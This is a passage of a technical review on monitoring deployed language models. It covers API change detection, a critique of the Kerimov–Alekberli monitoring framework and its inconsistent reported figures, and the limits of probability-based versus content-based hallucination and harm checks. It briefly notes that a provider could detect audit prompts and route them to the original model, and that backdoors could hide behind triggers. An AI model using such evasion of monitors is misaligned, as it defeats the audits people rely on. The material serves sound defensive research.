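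In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequency, and averaged it over five prompts. For a 50/50 prompt, three new samples give an average distance of 0.25 if the model has not changed, and a distance of 0.5 if it now always chooses the same token. The chance that an unchanged model reaches 0.5 on all five such prompts is about one in a thousand.

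On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices. Model equality testing scored only 0.61 at the same cost, even after the researchers improved it by setting the temperature to zero. Model equality testing needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, hence the claim that B3IT is thirty times cheaper. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. Logprob tracking was slightly better overall, so using only tokens reduces accuracy a little.

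Border inputs were also easy to find on commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive endpoints from 34 providers, using 1,000 prompts each, and found at least one border input on 73% of them. The share rose to 78% when they tried 2,000 prompts and included endpoints that reason before answering. An auditor can learn almost nothing about one model from another model's border input, so each model needs its own search, but a search costs less than a cent on average.

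In a separate test, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others, both on endpoints serving DeepSeek-V3, may reflect a similar replacement. As with logprob tracking, the detection rate is unknown because there was no complete record of real changes.

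The rule for counting a change was again strict. The average distance had to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more, so a bug that the provider fixed within three days would not count. The threshold could also miss a permanent change. If a prompt that gave one token 60% of the time now always gives it, the distance is only 0.4.

### What a detected change means

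None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. New weights, a different system prompt and a new type of graphics processor can all shift the same logprobs. Logprob tracking once raised an alarm on a model served by Chutes when the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

A large shift isn't necessarily harmful. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with differences in accuracy on a programming benchmark and found only a moderate relationship, with an R² of 0.392. A small shift isn't necessarily safe, because a provider or an attacker could add a backdoor that barely affects the response to "x" but is dangerous when someone uses the trigger. An alarm is therefore a reason to run more expensive tests of the model's behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using logprob tracking this way, and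 suggest a CUSUM could make the alarms more sensitive.

Comparing an API with an official model is harder than comparing it with its own past outputs, because honest providers may use different temperatures, repetition penalties or default system prompts, all of which make P and Q differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by finding the temperature that best fits the whole batch of responses, then counting those that are still unusually improbable under the advertised model. This can also expose a provider that sends only some of its traffic to a cheaper model, since the count picks up individual improbable responses even when they barely change the average.

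The choice of prompt also matters for detecting partial substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether an auditor could detect a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model served in place of the 16-bit one. On a high-entropy prompt, the test detected 42% of the 4-bit responses, so about 72 queries would be enough to catch a provider that downgraded one request in ten. On a low-entropy prompt, it detected only 6%, close to the false-positive rate of 5%. This fits the Fisher calculation, in which a prompt with one dominant token reveals little, but detectability also varied with the model, so the paper doesn't claim a general law.

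A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, responses sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 output differed significantly from the official ones. But the paper warns that passing doesn't prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A provider could also recognize the monitoring requests and send those to the original model. One-letter prompts that request a single token are easy to recognize. The auditor can use longer and more varied prompts instead, but they cost more.

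### Which APIs still return logprobs

The most sensitive of these methods needs logprobs, which the leading closed models now mostly don't return. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob and temperature settings from their requests unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that several earlier models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, still returned logprobs with reasoning off, although some requests for more than one logprob per token caused server errors.

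Google has also restricted access to logprobs. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, and a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, said the feature stopped working from one day to the next. Reports about Gemini 2.5 conflict, and neither thread covers Gemini 4.

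Developers can call Claude through software written for OpenAI's API, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprob settings as "Ignored". Logprobs remain most accessible for open-weight models. In the 2025 survey by Chauvin and colleagues, endpoints serving Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models returned them, as did every available xAI model, but support varied by provider.

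B3IT doesn't need logprobs, but some other restrictions on new models still affect it. It works best at temperature zero, which OpenAI doesn't let customers set on GPT-6 Astra, and it requires the first token that the model generates. That token is unavailable if the model reasons first and the provider hides the reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues had to give up on two Amazon endpoints for this reason.

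Tests on complete responses still work in such cases, though the auditor has to pay for the hidden reasoning too. *AgentProv* (2026) compares tool choices instead of text. It gives the model a task and a list of tools, records which tool the model selects, and applies an MMD test to the choices. It distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its evaluation.

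## The Kerimov–Alekberli model: a general safety claim and what was measured

Each monitor described so far targets a particular failure. Karimov and Alekberli (2026), in *The Kerimov–Alekberli Model*, instead propose one rule for any autonomous system, from a computer network to a drone, and present it as a physical foundation for AI safety. (The model's name spells Karimov's surname differently.) In later papers, the two researchers apply the rule to language models and report that it flags 91% of hallucinations with no false alarms. The rule compares probability distributions, but the score in the hallucination study comes from counting words.

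### The April 2026 proposal

The operator starts with a safe distribution, P_safe, which describes the system when it behaves normally. The monitor estimates the current distribution P(t) from recent behaviour and raises an alarm when the KL divergence between the two first reaches a threshold δ(t):

T = min{ t : KL(P(t)‖P_safe) ≥ δ(t) }

T is the first-passage time, the moment when a random process first crosses a boundary. A single high value triggers the alarm, as in a Shewhart chart.

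The threshold adapts to recent conditions:

δ(t) = μ(t) + 3σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the last L divergences. If the last five were 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09, their mean is 0.10, their standard deviation is about 0.016, and the threshold is about 0.147. A noisier system gets a higher threshold. The monitor needs no examples of attacks or failures, which is an advantage when nobody knows what the next one will look like.

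The formula doesn't contain the Fisher metric, despite the paper's emphasis on geometry. Kerimov and Alekberli also give another definition, δ = k√det(g), where g is the Fisher metric and k is a constant chosen for the application. But this determinant depends on the coordinates. For the toy distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), √det(g) is 8.5 if the coordinates are two of the probabilities and 0.12 if they are two logits measured relative to the third. No choice of k can fix this, because as the distribution sharpens, the value rises in probability coordinates and falls in logit coordinates. The Fisher–Rao distance avoids this problem because it is the same in all coordinates.

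Karimov and Alekberli treat a crossing as both a statistical anomaly and an ethical violation. They say that safe behaviour has low entropy and that an attacker has to do physical work to push the system away from it. They base this on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat at the temperature of a working computer. Alekberli and Karimov (2026), in *Information-Geometric Energy Efficiency in Local Large Language Model Inference*, later estimate that a small Llama model uses 2.4 millijoules per token, more than 10¹⁷ times that minimum. Any energy needed to change KL would therefore be far too small to notice, and a monitor that computes KL from probabilities doesn't measure energy. A companion paper from the same day in April, *An Information-Geometric Framework for Stability Analysis of Large Language Models* (Karimov and Alekberli,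 2026), uses thermodynamics only as an analogy.

### The test on network traffic

Karimov and Alekberli tested the rule on NSL-KDD, a benchmark of network connections labelled as normal or as attacks. It has 125,973 connections for training and 22,544 for testing. They reduced the 41 features of each connection to ten numbers, then compared windows of 100 connections with normal traffic, modelling both as Gaussian distributions. Under that assumption, sampling noise alone would give a window of normal traffic an average divergence of about 0.3 nats, so it makes sense to compare each window's divergence with a typical value instead of zero. They set the threshold from 200 normal windows.

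| Detector | Accuracy | Attacks flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 89.4% | 87.1% | 12.1% |
| One-class SVM | 91.2% | 89.3% | 10.3% |
| Isolation forest | 92.7% | 91.5% | 8.9% |
| Kerimov–Alekberli | 96.8% | 94.2% | 3.2% |

The new rule also had an AUROC of 0.97. The one-class SVM and isolation forest are standard anomaly detectors.

These figures can't all be right. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of attacks flagged and the share of normal traffic passed, so it must lie between them. For the Kerimov–Alekberli rule, those shares are 94.2% and 96.8%, and an accuracy of 96.8% would mean that the test contained essentially no attacks. For each of the other three detectors, the reported accuracy is higher than both shares. The paper also gives a precision of 95.4% for the Kerimov–Alekberli rule, which implies that about 41% of the cases were attacks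 and that the accuracy was about 95.7%. The correction is small, but errors in all four rows make the comparison unreliable.

The paper also doesn't explain how a single score for 100 connections is used to classify each connection. One of its figures shows lower Fisher information for anomalies and another shows higher, yet Karimov and Alekberli cite both to support the same lemma. They mention a drone flight simulation in the abstract but give no numerical results for it.

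The test did not use a language model. At best, it shows that network attacks change the statistics of traffic, which is little evidence about whether a false sentence changes a next-token distribution.

### What the stability theorem assumes

The paper's main theorem is that a system is "ethically stable" if and only if its divergence never exceeds the threshold. To argue that a stable system stays below the threshold, Kerimov and Alekberli use a standard result about diffusion. If the dynamics stay fixed and P_safe is the distribution in which the system eventually settles, the divergence from P_safe cannot rise. Any rise must then come from a disturbance, and they define every such disturbance as an anomaly. This definition would count harmless changes as violations, such as the large change in a chatbot's output distribution when a user switches from English to Spanish.

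The argument in the other direction has a more serious gap. It assumes that an unstable system has moved far from P_safe, then concludes that every significant deviation must exceed three standard deviations because normal fluctuations rarely do. This doesn't follow, just as the rarity of high fevers in healthy people doesn't mean that everyone who is seriously ill has one. The theorem's assumptions exclude any falsehood that a language model states as confidently as a fact.

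The moving threshold can also follow a slow rise in the divergence. Suppose the monitor uses the last 200 values, and the divergence has risen by a fixed amount c at every step over that period. The mean of those values is 100.5c below the current value, and three standard deviations come to about 174c, so the threshold stays about 73c above the current divergence however long the rise continues. A drift that starts abruptly may trigger an alarm in its early steps, but noise can hide a gradual one. Karimov and Alekberli propose a separate rule that treats any long-lasting rise as a violation, but they report no test of it. An operator could instead calculate the threshold once from data known to be normal, but the threshold would then no longer adapt.

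The false-alarm guarantee contains an arithmetic mistake. Karimov and Alekberli assume that the divergence is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails shrink at least as fast as a bell curve's, and claim that it has at most a 0.003 chance of exceeding its mean by three standard deviations. The standard sub-Gaussian bound for κ standard deviations is exp(−κ²/2), which is about 0.011 for κ = 3. The 0.003 figure is roughly the chance that a normal variable falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in either direction. Their experiment had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, higher than either bound.

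As with Itkin's per-token alarms, small false-alarm rates add up. Over 120 independent checks, a rate of 0.003 gives a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, and a rate of 0.011 gives 74%.

### Comparing each token with the one before

A text generator has no single safe next-token distribution, because the right distribution depends on the text so far. Darrin and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over whole responses, and Chauvin and colleagues by holding the prompt fixed. Alekberli and Karimov (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Reduction in Open-Source Large Language Models*, use the previous step as the reference instead. An alarm goes off the first time that

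KL(Pₜ‖Pₜ₋₁) > 0.065

where Pₜ is the next-token distribution at step t. The threshold is now fixed, and P_safe has disappeared.

Ordinary text routinely exceeds this threshold, even when the sentence is correct and the model has done nothing unusual. For example, a model might give a full stop a probability of 0.0001 after "The capital of France is", and 0.9 once "Paris" is added. The full stop alone then contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.0001) ≈ 8.2 nats. All the other tokens together can reduce the total by at most 0.23 nats, so the divergence is about 8 nats, more than 120 times the threshold.

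Much smaller changes can trigger an alarm. A move from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives a divergence of 0.027 and no alarm, but a move from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to the same distribution gives 0.097, and the monitor reports a departure from stable generation. A model that keeps repeating one token has nearly the same distribution at every step, so its divergence is close to zero. The translation model that answered Catalan with a long run of the letter a would therefore look almost perfectly stable.

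In the energy paper, Alekberli and Karimov report step-by-step divergences for seven models, each writing a short Python program. For Qwen3-32B, they list 562 crossings in 5,708 tokens, with a maximum divergence of 0.76 nats. That maximum is surprisingly low, because in program code one nearly certain token often follows a different one, and each such switch should produce a divergence of several nats. For four other models, they list peaks of 0.24 to 0.32 nats but no crossings, although all those peaks are above 0.065.

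They don't explain how they obtained these distributions from Ollama, the program that ran the models. In the hallucination study, posted the same day and using the same version of Ollama, they write that Ollama's standard API doesn't expose these distributions.

Alekberli and Karimov report a 38% energy saving for each of the seven models, including the four with no alarms, where the monitor would have had no reason to intervene. Their formula multiplies each model's baseline energy by 0.62, so the saving appears to be assumed rather than measured.

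### The word-count score in the hallucination study

In the hallucination study, six open-weight models each answered 20 factual questions, giving 120 responses. Alekberli and Karimov counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer as a string of text, and as a hallucination otherwise. By this test, 98 were correct and 22 were hallucinations. They report that their monitor flagged 20 of the 22 hallucinations and none of the correct responses.

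Without access to the next-token distributions, they used what they call a proxy for KL divergence:

score = max(0.004, 0.016 + 0.015h + 0.10/(w + 1))

Here h is the number of hedging phrases, such as "maybe" or "I think", and w is the number of words in the response. The formula contains no probabilities. The 0.004 has no effect, since the other expression is always above 0.016. Alekberli and Karimov reason that hallucinated answers tend to be shorter and more hedged.

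A response with no hedging scores above 0.065 only if 0.10/(w + 1) is greater than 0.049, which requires w to be 0 or 1. A one-word answer scores 0.066 and a two-word answer scores 0.049.

| Hedging phrases | Longest response that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 word |
| 1 | 1 word |
| 2 | 4 words |
| 3 | 23 words |
| 4 or more | Any length |

When a model is asked for the capital of Canada, the correct answer "Ottawa" scores 0.066 and triggers an alarm, while the incorrect answer "The capital of Canada is Toronto" scores 0.030 and passes.

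The claim of no false positives conflicts with the study's results. The smaller Gemma 3 model answered all 20 questions correctly, yet its highest score was 0.070. Llama 3.1's highest score was also 0.070, while its only wrong answer scored 0.053. So at least two correct answers must have scored above the threshold. The number is probably higher, because the Gemma model's average score was 0.060. An unhedged answer below the threshold can score at most 0.049, and Alekberli and Karimov state that scores never exceed 0.070. If the Gemma model didn't hedge, about half of its 20 correct answers must have been above the threshold.

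### One model accounts for nearly all the detections

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accounted for 19 of the 20 detections. It failed on every question except the one about when the Soviet Union dissolved. Its supposed hallucinations include its answers about the chemical formula for table salt and the capital of Canada. Alekberli and Karimov limited every response to 150 tokens and acknowledge that this may have cut off the model's reasoning before it reached an answer. They still describe the result as a conflict between long reasoning and factual precision.

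Truncation is an inference, but the study's other figures support it. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.2 seconds per response at 24.1 tokens per second, or about 149 tokens, almost exactly the limit. All 19 failures also had the maximum score of 0.070, which under the formula an unhedged response can reach only if it contains no words. Most likely, the model reached the limit while still reasoning, so the scorer received an empty answer. In that case, the monitor would have detected missing answers, not false statements. Detecting missing answers is useful but doesn't require information geometry.

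The other five models made three errors in 100 responses. The monitor flagged one of them, Phi-4-mini's answer about whether Mount Everest is in Nepal, which Alekberli and Karimov call borderline. It missed Llama 3.1's answer of 340 metres per second for the speed of sound, where the expected value was 343, and a Llama 3.2 answer that failed to name Barack Obama. Three errors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Alekberli and Karimov compare their 90.9% with a range of 72% to 88% for semantic entropy, but that range comes from other researchers' experiments on different questions.

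### Where the threshold of 0.065 came from

In the hallucination study, Alekberli and Karimov write that they derived the 0.065 threshold analytically from the average Fisher curvature of output distributions in the Llama family, and they contrast it with thresholds that other researchers tune on data. They show no derivation. In the energy paper, they suggest that the same threshold reflects a universal property of stable text generation.

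*Operationalising the Kerimov–Alekberli Framework for Edge LLM Monitoring* (Alekberli and Karimov, 2026), a revised version of the energy paper released sixteen days later, describes the threshold differently, as the mean plus 1.5 standard deviations, calculated from 80 stable sequences. With the reported mean of 0.042 and standard deviation of 0.016, this gives 0.066 rather than 0.065.

They credit the 80 sequences to the April paper that introduced the model, but that paper's only numerical results are for network traffic. The companion paper from April does contain 80 observations, but these are ratings of four language models on 20 scenarios for qualities such as usefulness and consistency, not KL divergences.

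The values 0.042 and 0.016 appear in the hallucination study as the mean and standard deviation of the word-count score for correct answers. If they came from there, Alekberli and Karimov set the threshold using some of the same answers on which they reported 20 detections out of 22. They state that their calibration and evaluation data don't overlap, which could be true of the later experiment but would not be true of the hallucination study.

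### The plan to use real logits

Alekberli and Karimov are much more candid about the score in the revised energy paper, where they call it a linguistic heuristic and write that it does not detect geometric instability in the model's distributions. They also found that it never raised an alarm in 370 evaluations at temperature zero or with a fixed random seed, and attribute this to longer, more confident responses. DeepSeek-R1, which had triggered 19 alarms in the hallucination study, triggered none on ten new prompts. They say this is because long reasoning gives a low score whether or not the answer is right. This fits the idea that truncation caused the earlier alarms.

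The revised paper also replaces the uniform 38% saving with a new experiment. When a response scores above 0.065, the system generates another with half the token limit. This shortened three models' responses by 31% to 35% on average. But Alekberli and Karimov acknowledge that the system uses more computation in total, because it must generate the full response before scoring it.

The results of this experiment don't fit the formula well either. The formula gives higher scores to shorter responses, but flagged responses averaged 71 tokens and unflagged ones 45.5. A 71-token response has roughly 50 words and would need at least four hedging phrases to trigger an alarm. Yet about eight in ten of Llama 3.2's responses triggered alarms, on prompts that asked for simple facts, explanations and a definition. The software may have used a different formula from the one in the paper.

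Alekberli and Karimov next plan to compute KL(Pₜ‖Pₜ₋₁) at every token directly from the logits, using open-weight model software that provides them. As of early December 2026, they don't appear to have published such a study. Their June paper, *Spectral Perturbation of the Empirical Fisher Information Matrix under Weight Quantization* (Alekberli and Karimov, 2026), is about how quantization affects the Fisher matrix.

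Their other work on monitoring uses artificial data. KA-LLM, Karimov and Alekberli's method for detecting gradual changes in a language model's behaviour, caught 57% of 30 changes in a simulation with no false alarms. CUSUM had the same detection rate, but they claim that KA-LLM has the advantage of also identifying which subject area has changed. *Adaptive Geometry of Drift* (Karimov and Alekberli, 2026) tests a monitor that switches between divergences as conditions change. On simulated Gaussian data with a change at step 100, the monitor raised its alarm at step 115 on average, the same as one that always used KL.

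A test on real logits would need a new threshold, since ordinary punctuation can produce a divergence of 8 nats. It would also need to compare the result with token entropy, which takes almost no extra compute to calculate from the same logits.

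## What checks that read the text can catch and probabilities cannot

Even a monitor with exact logits at every token will miss some errors, because false or harmful text can have ordinary probabilities. Checks that read the text can catch many of these errors, although they take more compute and miss some errors too.

### Three errors with ordinary probabilities

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, "Canberra" 0.02 and a third token 0.01. The entropy is only 0.15 nats, so an entropy monitor would not flag the answer. A better-informed model might swap the first two probabilities and answer "Canberra" with the same entropy, the same logprob and the same distance from the uniform distribution. None of these scores can distinguish the false answer from the true one, but a fact-checker can do so by looking up the capital.

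The second case is a harmful answer that is ordinary for the model. A model without safety training may answer requests for weapon instructions as routinely as requests for recipes. If both kinds of answer have the same distribution of token entropies, no entropy threshold will separate them. Recalibrating on the model's own outputs doesn't help, because harmful answers are normal for that model. A check that reads the text can instead apply a definition of harm written by people.

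In the third case, one likely token reverses the meaning. Suppose a model is writing about a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. After "In pregnancy, it is", it gives "not" a probability of 0.55, "safe" 0.40 and a third token 0.05. If the sampler draws "safe", the advice is dangerous. The entropy at that step is 0.85 nats whichever token the sampler draws, because it is computed from the distribution before the draw. Drawing "safe" instead of "not" raises the token's negative logprob from 0.60 to 0.92, which raises the average over a 200-token answer by 0.0016. A monitor that flagged every step with an entropy of 0.85 would also flag the correct sentence and many harmless choices between synonyms. The same problem arises if the model splits its probability between a dose of 5 mg and one of 50 mg.

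### How often models are confidently wrong

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model could answer. They chose questions that a model consistently got right, then asked them again after a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project. They kept the cases where the model now got the answer wrong and measured its certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

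The threshold separating certain from uncertain answers was the one that made the fewest mistakes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Even an operator with labelled data and the best threshold would therefore have missed that share of errors.

Instruction tuning made Mistral's errors more confident. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one above 0.9. Some confident errors also recurred when the preamble changed. For Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under two different preambles overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

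These percentages don't estimate how often models are confidently wrong in ordinary use, because the preambles were meant to provoke mistakes. The study also excluded questions for which the model had learned a false answer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies self-consistent errors, which it defines as wrong answers whose meaning the model repeats in all of 15 further samples. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A larger model's remaining errors are therefore harder to detect on average.

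The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because it measures variation in meaning across sampled answers and these errors are defined by a lack of such variation. The drop in detection performance for token probability is more informative, because the definition does not require these answers to be probable.

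A model can still be confident and wrong when it uses retrieval, which gives it relevant documents before it answers. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) measured token entropy in 2,000 such answers and found that 94% of those with low entropy were factually grounded, which leaves about 6% that were confident and wrong. On particular tasks, entropy can also be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found for questions about citations.

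Most leading closed models no longer return logprobs, so studies of them usually ask the model to state its confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs stated a numerical confidence for 167 wrong answers, and it was at least 80 out of 100 for 120 of them (72%). Under a revised scoring that counted fewer answers as wrong, the share fell to about 50%. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), wrong answers to legal questions with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 made up 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

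Stated confidence differs from token probability, so a monitor with logprobs might have detected uncertainty in some of these errors. The measured rate of very confident errors also depends on the estimator. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found many such errors in competition mathematics under one estimator, while legal questions stood out under another.

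### A limit on every test of the same evidence

There is a general limit on how well any monitor can do with given evidence. Let P be the distribution of what the monitor observes when generation is normal, and Q the distribution when it is anomalous. The observation could be one sampled token, an average entropy or a full list of logprobs. The total variation distance, which B3IT applies to token frequencies, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of observations R. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives this definition and an equivalent sum:

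TV(P, Q) = max over R of |P(R) − Q(R)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

A test raises an alarm on some set of observations R. Its false-positive rate is P(R) and its true-positive rate is Q(R), so

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

Adding randomness to the test can't beat this limit, because a randomized test only averages over such sets. Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies to the detection of AI-written text, connects the limit to KL divergence:

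TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

With a KL of 0.02 nats, the advantage is at most √0.01 = 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of normal cases can catch at most 15% of anomalous ones. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives an upper bound on AUROC by Sadasivan and colleagues of ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 for a TV of 0.1.

The toy distributions p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) come close to this case. Their KL divergence is 0.0268, so Pinsker's inequality limits the advantage to 0.116. The exact limit is the total variation distance, which is 0.1. A monitor that sees one sampled token reaches this exact limit by raising an alarm on the second token, which has a probability of 20% under p and 30% under q.

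The bound uses the KL between distributions of what the monitor observes. This equals the KL between two next-token distributions only if the monitor observes just a sampled token. If p were always the normal distribution and q always the anomalous one, a monitor that could read all the probabilities would tell them apart immediately. But for hallucination, P and Q describe how the model's probabilities vary across true and false answers, and those ranges overlap heavily.

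Independent observations help because their divergences add. At 0.02 nats each, 25 observations have a total KL of 0.5, which raises the limit on the advantage to 0.5. At 100 observations the limit reaches 1 and is no longer a constraint. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a result by Chakraborty and colleagues that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples. For the toy pair, an auditor needs about 200 draws to catch 95% of changes at a false-positive rate of 5%.

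An auditor checking whether an API has changed can get those draws by repeating a prompt. A hallucination monitor can't get them from a single answer because the tokens in an answer depend on each other, and once the model has generated a false name, later tokens may add almost no further evidence. Sampling more answers doesn't help if the model confidently repeats the error, because 100 observations with zero divergence still add up to zero.

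The limit applies to every test of the same observations, including one run by a large language model. A content-based check gains by using other information. The answers "Sydney" and "Canberra" are easy to tell apart as words, but they can look identical in a summary such as entropy. The checker also needs to know which answer is false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point formally. In its model, detection is usually impossible for a detector that learns only from true statements, but one that also sees labelled false statements can always succeed eventually. For harmful text, the equivalent of those labels is a written policy on what counts as harm.

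### Turning a verifier's score into an alarm

A verifier is a separate model that scores an answer as it develops. Schirmer and colleagues asked whether such a score needs elaborate statistics to become a useful alarm. Their monitor, which they presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold λ:

alarm at the first step t with sₜ < λ

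They choose λ by risk control, using labelled answers. The simpler version limits the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 good answers and a target of 5%, it allows four to trigger an alarm. The stricter version uses an upper confidence bound so that the limit holds for nearly all calibration sets. With an exact binomial bound at 95% confidence and the same target, it would allow only one of the 99 to trigger an alarm, and so would miss some bad answers that the simpler version catches.

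Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two forms of e-valuator, a sequential test. At every step, e-valuator uses a trained classifier to estimate how many times more likely the scores so far are in failed answers than in successful ones. It raises an alarm when this ratio is large enough. All the monitors received the same verifier scores.

The first experiment used step-by-step mathematics solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. The verifier was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained to judge individual steps. The stricter threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the form of e-valuator that kept to its false-alarm limit. The other form caught more when the limit was low, but on Mistral's solutions it exceeded limits of 5% and 10%. The simple thresholds raised an alarm about halfway through a wrong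 solution on average, and the e-valuators did so much later.

Two further experiments tested the threshold monitors on harmful text. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the verifier was a small model trained on that dataset to judge every token, and the monitors caught nearly all the harmful responses. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, the verifier was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and the monitors caught less than 80%. The quality of the verifier thus mattered more than the choice of statistical method.

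A verifier caught far more of Mistral's wrong solutions than token logprobs did, but it is about as large as Mistral, so the operator has to run a second model of that size.

### What current classifiers and judges achieve

Safety classifiers can be much smaller. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight classifier with 0.8 billion parameters that reads the prompt and scores every token of the response. Its training data follows a list of 46 written policies, 29 of them on harmful content. The classifier stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. On an H100 GPU handling 64 responses at once, it takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response, or about 0.2 seconds for a 500-token answer.

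The classifier had an average F1 score of 83.6 on six English benchmarks. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught. If both shares were 83.6%, the classifier would miss about one in six harmful responses, and about one in six of its flags would be wrong.

Lenin and colleagues also found that an earlier version made little use of the responses. When given one safe and one harmful response to the same prompt, it classified both correctly only 13.9% of the time. In its training data, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so it could do well by judging the prompt alone. Further training on responses that turned harmful partway through raised the average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives by 38%.

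*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05% of production traffic. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. Its first stage is a lightweight classifier that uses Claude's internal activations to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Only someone who runs the model can use the first stage, because it needs those activations.

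For factual errors, operators more often use a language model as a judge. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with cheaper decision models, which return a verdict and a probability instead of writing text. The table shows results on RAGTruth, the collection Itkin used to measure detection delay. Each judge received the source document along with the response.

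| Judge | Clean responses flagged | Hallucinated responses missed | Cost per 1,000 responses | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 5.9% | $4.10 | 2.0 s |
| jev | 14.4% | 20.6% | $0.08 | 0.28 s |
| Perplexity Decider | 3.2% | 31.5% | $0.03 | 0.34 s |

The two error rates average about 17% for all three, but GPT-6 Sol would suit a hospital that can review many false alarms, while Perplexity Decider would suit a service that cannot. The cheaper models were weaker on other tasks. jev missed 49% of contradictions within the text in one dataset and 81% in another.

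### Where content-based checks fail

A check can misread the evidence. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier compared claims with official guidelines and flagged 606 claims. Human auditors classified 284 of the flags as real hallucinations and 235 as the verifier's mistakes. A second model confirmed 234 of the real hallucinations and did not confirm 122 of the mistakes. Requiring both models to agree would remove about half of the mistaken flags, but it would also remove the flags on 50 real hallucinations.

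A judge can also lack the knowledge it needs. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared judges against probability scores and agreement between samples. On Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.84 and the best probability score had 0.79. On GPT-4o's answers, the best judge had 0.65 and the best probability score had 0.68. A judge has less advantage when the model it checks has most of the judge's knowledge.

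All the methods failed on 500 questions that have no known answer. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and the best judge reached only 0.53. Chauhan counted a response as a confident fabrication unless it contained a phrase such as "I don't know", which put about 90% of responses in that category. Some of these responses may have handled the question sensibly without using such a phrase, so the labels could partly explain the poor results. Chauhan recommends refusing such questions or running a search before scoring any answer.

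Content-based checks also miss changes to a model that leave its text plausible. If a provider replaces a model with a cheaper one, a judge may approve every response from both. Logprob tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning from one-token responses, which contain almost no text for a judge to assess.

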